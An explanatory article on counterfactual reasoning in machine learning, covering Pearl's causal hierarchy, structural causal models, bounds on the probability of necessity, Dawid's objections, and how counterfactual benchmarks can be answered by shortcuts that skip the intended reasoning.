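# Evaluating counterfactual reasoning in machine-learning systems: what benchmarks measure and where they mislead

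## What a counterfactual question is and how an answer is computed

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. For example, a doctor reviewing a death might ask whether another treatment would have saved the patient, and an engineer reviewing an outage might ask whether the system would have stayed up without last night's update. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists both kinds of review among the practical uses of counterfactual reasoning by AI systems. Researchers have built tests of how well AI systems answer these questions, mostly for language models and sometimes for systems that handle images and video.

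Tests of counterfactual reasoning are hard to build because nobody can observe what would have happened, so the correct answer has to come from another source. A system can also often produce that answer without doing the reasoning the test is meant to examine.

### One headache, three questions

An associational query is about which values tend to occur together when no one intervenes to change them. One example is how often people who have taken an aspirin for a headache are free of it an hour later. Records of past headaches are enough to answer this.

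The person with the headache probably wants to know instead, "If I take an aspirin now, will it go away?" This is an interventional query, about what happens when someone sets a variable to a value. The records can mislead here if, for example, people take aspirin only for mild headaches, which would have passed anyway.

A person takes aspirin for a headache, and an hour later the headache has gone. If the person then asks whether it would have gone without the aspirin, the question is counterfactual. It concerns one headache that is already over, and a good answer has to use what is known about how that headache went.

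The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three types of query as a hierarchy, the "ladder of causation", whose rungs correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives each rung its own notation:

- P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where one sees x.
- P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes x the case.
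- P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′.

Pearl's example of a counterfactual question is what salary Joe would have earned had he finished college, given his actual salary and his actual two years there. In the notation, the facts are written to the right of the bar, and the subscript shows what is changed, here finishing college.

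A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer associational and interventional ones, but the reverse does not hold. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that knowledge from a lower level of this hierarchy almost never settles every question at a higher one. The same hierarchy appears in work on systems that predict video. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a system trained only on video learns how scenes tend to unfold, while one that also receives the actions taken begins to approximate the effects of interventions.

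A query is counterfactual if its answer draws on how the case actually turned out. Its grammar doesn't reliably show which rung it belongs to. As Pearl points out, "What will happen if we double the price?" can be reworded as "What would happen had the price been twice its current value?" and still be about the effect of an action. *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that interventions concern populations and counterfactuals concern single instances. This mostly works, but a doctor's question about what a drug will do for one patient who has not yet taken it is also interventional.

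### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Computing an answer takes a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. In the formal definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, a model has four parts: the background factors U, the variables V that the model explains, a set F containing one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors. Each function has the form

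v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the direct causes of the variable ("parents" in the jargon) and u_i for the background factors that bear on it. The arrow runs one way: changing the right-hand side changes the left, and never the other way round.

All the randomness in such a model comes from the background factors, U. Once these have values for a given case, the equations determine every other variable, provided no variable causes itself through a loop. In practice, U often represents whatever is particular to a patient or customer that the model does not describe explicitly.

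The do-operator, written do(X = x), represents an intervention. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged, so the variables that used to determine X no longer affect it. With do(aspirin), the severity of the headache no longer influences who takes the tablet, which is why intervening can give a different answer from observing. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) credits the operator to a 1992 paper by Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl, though economists were modifying equations in a similar way in the 1940s.

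Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to illustrate the distinction between observing a value and setting it. An observer learns only the sum of the dice and the difference between them. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 regardless of the roll, the dice are unaffected, and the probability that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

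### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for answering a counterfactual query from a model. About the smallest model that shows it working is

Response = Dose + U

where U covers everything about a patient, other than the dose, that affects the response. A patient received dose 2 and showed response 5. What would the response have been with dose 4?

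1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factor from what happened. Since 5 = 2 + U, this patient's U is 3.
2. **Action.** Apply do(Dose = 4), replacing whatever led the doctor to choose dose 2 with the constant 4.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the inferred background factor: 4 + 3 = 7.

The value U = 3 stays the same in the actual and imagined cases. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, compares this to asking how a game would have gone with a different move but "the same" die roll.

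The response of 5 does not pass over in this way. It serves once, as evidence about U, and then the procedure lets go of it. Pearl makes the point with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy's death stays fixed while they think it over. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge that one they run history again with Oswald holding his fire, and leave Kennedy's fate open. (Philosophers have proposed other readings of such sentences, of which David Lewis's account in terms of possible worlds is the best known.)

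Without the abduction step, the procedure answers interventional queries. Suppose that U is 1, 2 or 3, each equally common among patients. A doctor who gives dose 4 to a new patient can expect a response of 5, 6 or 7, with an average of 6. The calculation uses no patient's observed outcome, so the three values of U remain equally likely.

Dropping the action step instead gives the answer to an associational query. Suppose that doctors reserve dose 4 for patients whose U is 1. Then everyone seen on dose 4 shows response 5, because we can infer from the dose that the patient's U is 1. The same model therefore gives 5 for patients seen on dose 4, an average of 6 for patients put on dose 4 by intervention, and 7 for the particular patient who had dose 2, if that patient had been given dose 4 instead. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) state the general rule in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious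 Variations*, where the procedure handles associational queries when there is no action and interventional queries when there is an action but no abduction.

Usually, unlike in this example, several values of the background factors U fit the evidence, and abduction gives each value a revised probability. Bareinboim and colleagues work through an invented case. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this model.

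Giving the drug to everyone would leave only 25% of patients alive (the resistant quarter), while giving it to no one would leave 40% alive. The drug still looks good when patients who took it are compared with those who did not, because 74% of the first group survived, against 32% of the second.

The drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died. Dying untreated is evidence that a patient was not resistant, so abduction lowers the share of resistant people in this group from 25% to about 2%, and only resistant people survive the drug. For the untreated patients who survived, the same calculation gives a survival rate of about 11% with the drug, so it would have killed roughly nine in ten of them. These results show that the doctors were choosing their patients well, which we could not have inferred from either the 74% or the 25%.

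### Other uses of the word

Machine-learning researchers also use "counterfactual" for things that involve no such calculation. In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is a change to the inputs that would flip a model's prediction. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that the system would have predicted an interview if their résumé had mentioned Python and AI. The explanation describes the predictive model, which may rely on correlations alone. It also starts from the desired prediction and looks for a change that would produce it, whereas causal inference starts from a change and estimates its effect. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) sorts the uses into explanation, fairness auditing, recourse (telling people how to get a better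 decision) and causal inference. A "counterfactual example" can also be an input edited slightly so that the prediction changes, which developers may add to the training data. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) surveys work of this sort. Researchers also use the word for familiar tasks under altered rules, such as addition in base nine or chess with two pieces' starting squares exchanged. Such a task can show whether a skill depends on the usual conventions, but it contains no actual case whose background factors a system would have to infer.

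### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a set of questions with a method of scoring the answers. Each question and its correct answer form an item. The dose example could supply this question: "A patient's response equals the dose plus a personal constant. On dose 2 the response was 5. What would it have been on dose 4?" The answer key contains the answers that count as correct, here 7, and the assumptions the benchmark's makers used to derive them.

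The usual score is accuracy, which NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score to expect from guessing. For yes-or-no items, the chance level is 50% if half the correct answers are "yes". If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a system that always answers "yes" scores 70%. Small tests also add noise, so a system that guesses on 100 balanced yes-or-no items will often score anywhere between 45% and 55%.

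NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's specific items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions that those items, in effect, sample. Two systems can differ clearly on the items without differing clearly across the population, since some of the gap may come from which questions were included. Anyone who says that a model "is good at counterfactual reasoning" is making a claim about the wider population, and is also inferring an ability from performance on those questions.

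That further step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things they could not check directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks, splitting each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claims its authors made. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A poor match between any of these parts can make the claim invalid.

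A system could answer the dose item correctly without working out U, by adding the dose increase of 2 to the old response to get 7. This shortcut is valid for this equation but would give the wrong answer if the dose and personal constant were multiplied. A test made up entirely of additive items therefore could not distinguish a system that follows the three steps from one that adds the difference. A system may also reproduce an answer from its training data or rely on a feature of the wording that happens to correlate with "yes".

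Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Where the correct answer comes from

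Tests of counterfactual reasoning have a further difficulty that mathematics tests do not, because no one can observe both of the outcomes being compared. The statistician Paul Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the example of a fourth grader who could spend the year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. At the end of the year, the student will have a test score under only one of the programs.

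To learn what a light switch does, one can flick it and compare the room before and after, assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption would be doubtful if the light had been flickering on its own all evening. Holland describes two general ways around the problem of not seeing what would have happened otherwise. A scientist can assume that a unit behaves the same way on different occasions, as with the switch, or can estimate an average over many units instead of an effect for each one. Both approaches rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The average also answers only an interventional query. It does not identify which of the patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment, because, as Pearl notes, nobody can test the same patients both with and without it.

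Benchmark designers therefore cannot look up the correct answer to a counterfactual question about the real world and have to get it from a model, a simulator or a person's judgement.

A counterfactual answer computed from a model's equations is exact, but only relative to those equations. If the rule for the patient on dose 2 were Response = Dose × U, the same observation would give U = 2.5, and dose 4 would have produced a response of 10. The patient's record gives no reason to prefer 7 to 10. A benchmark item that leaves out the rule therefore has no single correct answer, even if one answer seems more natural.

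To answer a counterfactual question, a simulator can rerun a scene from the same starting state with one thing changed. The program stores the background factors, so it can hold them fixed, and the answers are only as accurate as the program's physics. For questions in everyday language, no one has equations to compute an answer, so people have to rely on judgement.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes existing benchmarks that judge answers in different ways. CounterBench checks whether a model derives the right value or yes-or-no answer in a formally specified setting. CRASS compares responses with answers that people have validated. IfQA scores responses by exact match and word overlap with reference answers, so a response can lose credit for a defensible conclusion that the reference answers don't include.

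## Why the effects of actions do not settle what would have happened

In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who gets a treatment, so the treated and untreated groups differ only by luck when the trial starts. With a large enough trial, they can estimate the recovery rates with and without treatment to any desired precision. They may still be unable to tell whether a particular patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it, because different mechanisms can produce the same rates.

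### Two models that agree on every experiment

Let X be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. X and a background factor U are each set to 0 or 1 by independent flips of a fair coin. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match.

| | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
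|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| U = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

Each row covers half the patients, and every column contains one recovery, so half the patients recover under either model if everyone is treated, and half recover if no one is. Observing patients without intervening doesn't distinguish the models either, because each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both.

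Suppose a patient takes the treatment and recovers. Under model A, this patient's U must be 1, so the patient would also have recovered without treatment. Under model B, a treated patient recovers only if U is 0, so this patient would have stayed ill without treatment. The probability that this patient would have recovered untreated is therefore 1 under model A and 0 under model B.

In model A, the treatment has no effect on anyone. In model B, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated, so the effects cancel in the average. Bareinboim and colleagues use a version of this pair, adapted from Pearl, in which a patient took the treatment and died. Under one model the patient would have died anyway, and under the other the treatment caused the death.

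The models disagree only because U stays the same in the actual and the imagined case. If the second coin were tossed again for the imagined case, both models would give a 50% chance of recovery. *Counterfactual Spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) lets the modeller choose how much the two cases share, from nothing to everything. Structural causal models set this amount to the maximum.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

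This pair is typical. The causal hierarchy theorem, a result by Bareinboim and colleagues about the levels of Pearl's hierarchy, implies that almost every structural causal model has a counterpart that gives the same results in all experiments but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

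The effects of actions do sometimes settle what would have happened. Suppose that X is a fair coin and Y simply copies X. In experiments, Y = 1 every time someone sets X to 1, and Y = 0 every time someone sets it to 0. Individuals therefore cannot differ in how they respond, so the experiments determine every counterfactual answer. By contrast, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, observations never determine all the effects of interventions.

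People who write test questions do not choose their models at random, so exceptions that would have probability zero in a random draw can be common in a benchmark. For example, if an item states that a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, anyone who knows what the switch does can also answer the counterfactual question. The theorem also concerns the whole set of counterfactual questions about a model, and experiments may well settle a particular one. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of the field consists of finding assumptions under which lower-level data are enough to answer higher-level questions.

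*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that even in simple models with n yes-or-no variables, someone who already has the lower-level answers may need on the order of n² more bits of information to specify the higher-level ones.

### How far a trial narrows the answer

Trials usually give something between a definite answer and no information at all. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much they give for a quantity called the probability of necessity. This is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both in fact occurred. In symbols it is

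PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y)

where x means that the patient took the treatment, y that the patient recovered, and a prime negates either. Courts face the same question when they decide whether an exposure caused a plaintiff's illness.

Suppose that 70% of treated patients recover in a randomised trial, against 40% of untreated patients. Patients come in four kinds, depending on what would happen to them with and without the treatment. Nobody can tell which kind a given patient is, but the two rates limit how many there can be of each. Both of these populations of 100 fit the trial exactly:

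| Kind of patient | Fewest who need the treatment | Most who need the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40 | 10 |
| Recovers only if treated | 30 | 60 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers in neither case | 30 | 0 |

Seventy patients would recover if treated, and 40 would recover if untreated. At most 40 of the 70 would therefore recover either way, so at least 30 need the treatment to recover. At most 60 need it, because only 60 would fail to recover without it. Random assignment gives the treated group the same mix of patients as the whole population, so among treated patients who recovered, the share who would not have recovered untreated lies between 30/70 (0.43) and 60/70 (0.86).

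A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because the range does not come from sampling error. When half the patients recover in each group, as in models A and B, the same reasoning gives a range from 0 to 1, with model A at one end and model B at the other.

To get a single figure, researchers often assume monotonicity, which in this example means that the treatment never prevents a recovery. This sets the third row of the table to zero. The 40 patients who recover untreated then all recover with treatment too, leaving exactly 30 who need it, so the probability of necessity is 0.43. Epidemiologists call this figure the excess risk ratio, and Tian and Pearl complain that people who use it to attribute blame rarely state the assumption behind it. Without monotonicity, the figure is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity, provided nothing else distorts the comparison of the groups.

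The difference matters in court. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of illness, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. Suppose illness struck 70% of exposed people and 40% of unexposed people. The risk would rise by a factor of 1.75, so the plaintiff would lose under that rule, although the probability of necessity could be as high as 0.86.

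Data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. If the treatment harms no one, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate with nobody treated and the rate with everybody treated. The survival rates for the invented drug from Bareinboim and colleagues violate this condition. Survival is about 44% when doctors prescribe the drug as they see fit, above both the 40% with nobody treated and the 25% with everybody treated.

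Subgroup data can also reveal that a treatment harms some patients. Suppose the trial's 70% and 40% are averages over two equally large groups of patients. In one group the treatment raises recovery from 20% to 100%. In the other it lowers recovery from 60% to 40%, so it must be harming some people in that group. Calculating the limits for each group separately puts the overall probability of necessity between 0.57 and 0.86, which rules out 0.43. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some of the populations that would otherwise fit the data.

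Occasionally the data settle the matter without any assumption about harm. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug for his symptoms. In a clinical trial of the drug, 1.6% of patients given it died, compared with 1.4% of the others. The excess risk ratio is only 0.125, which helps the manufacturer's case. Outside the trial, half of the patients chose the drug, and 0.2% of them died, compared with 2.8% of those who avoided it.

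The trial shows that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Of the half who avoided the drug, 2.8% died, which is already 1.4% of all patients. So no one who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed the man in the lawsuit, with a probability of necessity of 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the case shows that combining a trial with ordinary records can answer a question that could not be answered from either one alone.

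### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks this kind of reasoning is flawed from the start. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities or check the modelling assumptions made about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid also held that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences, a principle he called Jeffreys's Law. Models A and B violate this principle. Dawid considers counterfactuals unnecessary for choosing what to do next, since comparing the probable results of the available actions is enough.

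Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that some of these assumptions can be tested, and gave monotonicity as an example. The comparison with ordinary records can indeed refute monotonicity, but passing it proves little, because both populations in the table above are compatible with a natural recovery rate of 50%, and the treatment harms 30 people in one of them.

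Pearl's more ambitious reply was that repetition can test counterfactual claims. If aspirin cured someone's headache, the claim that the headache would otherwise have stayed amounts to a prediction about that person's next headaches. Researchers could follow people over many episodes and check whether those whom aspirin seemed to help the first time benefit more than average later. Physicists test Ohm's law in a similar way. They can't pass two different currents through a resistor at the same moment, but they can easily test a claim about what the voltage would have been at another current.

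How well this works depends on whether the background factors persist. If U is a lasting trait, treating the same patient on one occasion and not on the next distinguishes model A from model B, because the outcome changes only under B. If U takes a new random value in each episode, the two models predict the same results however many episodes are observed. Tian and Pearl consider the assumption of persistence reasonable for physical devices and for a patient's genetic make-up, less reasonable for economies, and unavailable in quantum mechanics.

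Pearl also argued to Dawid that a wrong assumption behind a counterfactual conclusion does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and can be tested against those consequences if it has some. But practical consequences do not seem to always provide a test. The verdict in the drug lawsuit matters a great deal to both parties, but nothing that happens afterwards will reveal whether the dead man would have lived.

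Pearl believes that most practical decisions do involve counterfactual queries, because people usually decide in response to something they have observed. Tian and Pearl imagine Mr B, who has survived the disease without the drug and is now considering taking it for pain. The trial suggests a 1.6% risk of death and the records suggest 0.2%, but neither figure describes people who have already survived untreated. For them, the data are consistent with any risk from 0.2% to 3.1%. Tian and Pearl add that a new trial on such people would measure the risk directly. This gives some support to Dawid's position, since such a trial answers an interventional question about a narrower group.

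The dispute has since moved to medical policy. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to choose treatments by what would have happened under the alternative. The second population in the table illustrates their concern. The treatment there saves 60 patients in 100 and prevents 30 others from recovering. If recovery means survival, a doctor who considers a death caused by treatment more than twice as bad as a death caused by withholding it will not treat, and 40 patients will live instead of 70. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes more generally that, when the outcome is death, policies chosen on counterfactual grounds will usually let more people die. Someone could accept this argument about which quantities should guide decisions and still hold that questions about past cases have answers.

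More recent work has found that experimenters can observe some counterfactual quantities. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, study those that can be observed through what they call counterfactual randomisation. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes it, an experimenter changes the value that some mechanisms receive while others still receive the original. For example, two reviewers might read the same job application, with the applicant's age altered on one copy only. The experimenter then sees how one reviewer responds to the applicant's true age and how the other responds to a false one. Experimenters still cannot observe the probability of necessity, because it requires the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment.

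### What a test item has to supply

Dawid's objection has little force against an item that includes the equations, because the answer can then be calculated. It is much stronger against items like this one: "In a large trial, 70% of treated patients recovered and 40% of untreated patients did. Maria took the treatment and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?" Neither "yes" nor "no" follows from this information, so a benchmark that counts either as correct relies on an assumption that the item doesn't state.

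The writer can repair the item by supplying a mechanism that determines the answer in Maria's case. Suppose the writer replaces the percentages with an explanation that people with a certain gene recover only if treated, while people without it recover only if untreated. Maria's recovery then shows that she has the gene, so the answer is "no". If the explanation were instead that patients recover whenever they are young or treated, her recovery would not show whether she is young, and the answer would remain unknown.

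Another repair is to keep the percentages and add an assumption that determines the answer. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, the probability that Maria needed it to recover is 3/7, or 0.43. The item should ask for this probability rather than a "yes" or "no", because the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 57%.

The writer can also ask for the limits of the range, 0.43 and 0.86. This is better than accepting any number in between, because a system that answers 0.6 has no more support for it than for 0.5 or 0.8. If the answer key gives 0.43 and the item never mentions monotonicity, the benchmark penalizes a system that correctly reports the whole range and credits one that applies a familiar formula without checking whether it fits.

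The wording of the change also needs care. Park and colleagues consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. They contrast the student's chance of passing if somebody had forced them to attend with the chance if we had observed them attending. Observed attendance may be a sign that the student was more motivated to begin with, so the background factors can differ from the actual ones. An item that says only "if the student had attended" allows both readings, and the usual three-step procedure calculates the chance under forced attendance.

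### The effect of treatment on the treated

Authors disagree about how to classify one common type of question, which asks how a treatment affected the people who received it. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, describe a policy maker who is thinking of closing a job-training programme and wants to know how much its participants would have earned without it. People who enrol have particular needs and abilities, so the average effect on the whole population is the wrong figure. The query is P(Y_x = y | x′), the probability of outcome y under treatment x among people who in fact received x′. Comparing it with those people's actual outcomes gives the effect of treatment on the treated.

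Shpitser and Pearl class the query as counterfactual because it combines two incompatible settings, the treatment that people had and the one they did not. It is also counterfactual under the formal definition of the third level that Bareinboim and colleagues use. The procedure that Plecko and Bareinboim describe leads to the same classification, because the treatment a person took is evidence about that person's background factors, so the query needs abduction as well as action.

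The evidence contains no outcome, though. People choose a treatment before anyone knows how it will turn out, so a researcher could record each person's choice and then assign treatments regardless of it. Statisticians who avoid counterfactuals can treat that choice as a characteristic of the person, like age, and the query becomes an interventional one about people who share it. A theorem in Shpitser and Pearl's own paper supports this reading. They add to the model a variable W that has the same causes as the treatment and no effects, much like a written record of the choice. The original query then has the same solution as P(y | w, do(x)), which is interventional. Whether the query counts as counterfactual depends on whether "how the case turned out" includes the treatment a person took or only what followed. A benchmark may reasonably file such items under "counterfactual", but they do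 not test whether a system can reason from an observed outcome.

In a randomised trial where everyone takes the assigned treatment, the treated are a random sample, so the effect on them equals the average effect. When people choose between two options, a trial combined with ordinary records is enough to calculate the effect on those who choose the treatment. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 29 of every 100 patients take a drug and 71 do not. If nobody took it, 40 would survive. About 23 of the 71 who don't take it survive, so the other 17 must be among the 29 who take it. Roughly 60% of the drug's users would have survived without it, compared with the 74% who survive with it, so on average the drug helps the people who take it.

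With three or more doses this subtraction fails, because the remaining survivors could belong to more than one of the other dose groups. Researchers then need to know more about the causal structure. Shpitser and Pearl show that if researchers have measured every factor that influences both the choice of dose and the outcome, they can work out how people on dose x′ would have fared on dose x. They take the results of people on dose x within each category of those factors and weight the categories by how common they are among people on dose x′. If hidden common causes link the dose to the variables it directly affects, the records alone may not be enough. Shpitser and Pearl give an example in which the records determine the average effect of a dose but not its effect on people who took another dose.

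The question is harder when it also depends on the observed outcome, even with only two options. For the drug above, a trial and records together give the 60% exactly, but they only narrow the share of surviving users who would have died without the drug to between about 20% and 54%. In Bareinboim and colleagues' model the true share is 30%, but calculating it requires the model's equations.

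## Checking that a question needs the observed outcome

In the dose item described earlier, the reported response of 5 on dose 2 is the only way to find the patient's personal constant. If the item instead gave the rule as "the dose plus 3", the answer for dose 4 would still be 7, but anyone could get it from the rule alone.

A designer can tell these items apart by deleting the observed outcome and solving what is left. The version with "plus 3" still has the answer 7, so it is an interventional query, while the original no longer has a definite answer. The designer can also check in the other direction by telling the solver of the original item that the background factor, the constant, is 3. The answer is still 7, but the solver can skip the abduction step and only has to do one addition.

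Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many published tests of counterfactual reasoning, including those that have models add in base nine, don't require inferring background factors from the observed outcome, because the items hide nothing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise argues that a system generating alternative versions of an episode only produces something that fits the new conditions unless it has inferred the background factors of the original.

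Sometimes part of the background is already recorded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers what an AI agent would have done if its user had worded a request differently. The agent's software has the random numbers that helped pick each word of its output and can reuse them with the new request, so only the randomness in the agent's environment needs abduction.

When deleting the outcome, the designer also has to look for traces of it in the wording. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a CounterBench item that uses nonsense words. Blaf causes Ziklo, either one causes Trune, and Trune leads to Vork, which leads to Lumbo. Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring. Trune occurred, and the question is whether Lumbo would occur "if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo". The listed answer is "yes".

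Dai and colleagues consider the item ambiguous, but the answer is "yes" if causes always work and nothing else produces these events. Trune's occurrence then shows that Blaf occurred, and Blaf would have led to Lumbo even without Ziklo. Deleting the observation of Trune doesn't change the answer, because "instead of Ziklo" implies that Ziklo occurred, which only Blaf could have caused. The item depends on Trune only if the designer removes that phrase too, so that without the observation the chance of Lumbo is 20%.

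A yes-or-no answer can stay the same when the underlying probability changes. In the invented drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, compared with about 5% of all untreated patients. The answer to "Would the drug have saved this patient?" is "probably not" in both cases, so a system that ignores the death still answers correctly. Scoring the probability itself would reveal the error.

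### Evidence from before the change

A question can describe an actual case in detail and still be interventional. Suppose a patient had high blood pressure in March, and a question asks how likely the patient would have been to recover if a doctor had given a certain drug in April. Nothing done in April could have changed the blood pressure in March, so a researcher could answer the question by giving the drug to other patients with high blood pressure.

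In a structural causal model, do(X = x) can alter only X and the variables that X affects, directly or through others. Every other variable keeps its actual value, as *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) proves. If the evidence Z is one of these unaffected variables, then Z_x, its value after the change, is the same as Z. This gives

P(Y_x = y | Z = z) = P(Y_x = y | Z_x = z) = P(Y = y | do(x), Z = z)

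The expression on the left looks counterfactual, and the one on the right is an interventional query about cases where Z = z. The second equality is a general translation between the two notations. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) also uses this translation. Only the first equality requires that the change cannot affect the evidence.

The argument does not cover evidence about the changed variable's actual value. If the item adds that the patient took a different drug in April, it becomes a question about patients who received that drug, like the effect of treatment on the treated. This fact does not change the answer when the rest of the evidence accounts for every common cause of the doctor's choice and the recovery.

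Evidence that the change could have affected needs different treatment. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a bishop has made inflammatory remarks. The bishop may double down or stay quiet, the government may then remove the bishop from an official post, and the public may see a threat to religious freedom. The seriousness of the dispute influences all three, and the item gives the probabilities. In the actual case, the government left the bishop in post. The question is how likely the public would have been to see a threat if someone had forced the bishop to double down.

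Treating this as an interventional query means making the bishop double down and then considering only cases where the government still does nothing. The item's tables give a probability of 0.118 for public alarm in those cases. The counterfactual answer is higher, at 0.194, because the government's inaction is evidence about the actual case but need not carry over to the imagined one. The government might have reacted to the new remarks by removing the bishop, and in a serious dispute removal raises the chance of public alarm from 10% to 90%.

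The figure 0.194 also assumes that, once we know how serious the dispute is, the government's response to a quiet bishop gives no information about its response to an outspoken one. Without this assumption, the same tables allow any value from about 0.11 to 0.25. Dai and colleagues also wrote the item as a computer program, which builds in the assumption, but the printed story omits it.

### How many generated items fail

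Dai and colleagues built a program that draws random causal graphs of 3 to 10 yes-or-no variables, assigns probabilities, and produces questions of 18 types from all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. When the program ran without restrictions, a calculation from a lower rung could solve 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual items. They call such items "causally naive".

To find naive interventional items, they remove from the causal graph every arrow that leaves the treatment. Any remaining association between treatment and outcome must have another source, such as a common cause (headache severity, in the aspirin example). If the altered graph leaves no route for an association, given the evidence in the item, then observing the treatment and setting it give the same answer, and ordinary records are enough.

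For the simplest type of counterfactual item, they check whether any of the evidence lies downstream of the changed variable, and count the item as naive if none does. In one of their examples, X2 influences X1, and both influence X3. X2 was in fact 0, and the question is how likely X3 would be to equal 1 if someone forced X1 to be 1. The change cannot affect X2, and X3 has no other direct causes, so the answer is the probability table entry for X1 = 1 and X2 = 0. A reader could look it up without knowing anything about counterfactuals.

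The rates differ widely between types of counterfactual query. The table below also gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Dai and colleagues ran with extended reasoning switched off.

| Counterfactual query | Naive before filtering | Accuracy on naive items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an outcome, given evidence | 35.6% | 44.0% | 12.1% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 73.5% | 46.5% | 6.0% |
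| Direct effect, bypassing an intermediate variable | 95.5% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Indirect effect, through an intermediate variable | 95.5% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Probability of necessity | 0% | none | 18.5% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0% | none | 21.6% |

The last two types have no naive items because their definitions include the observed outcome. For example, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that a treatment would have produced the outcome in someone who had neither. The overall figure of 57.9% includes interventional items that reduce to associational ones, so it is not the share of counterfactual items that can be answered without the observed outcome. For the plain counterfactual type, the rate is 35.6%. That rate is a minimum, because Dai and colleagues note that an item can fail to meet their criterion and still have a shortcut.

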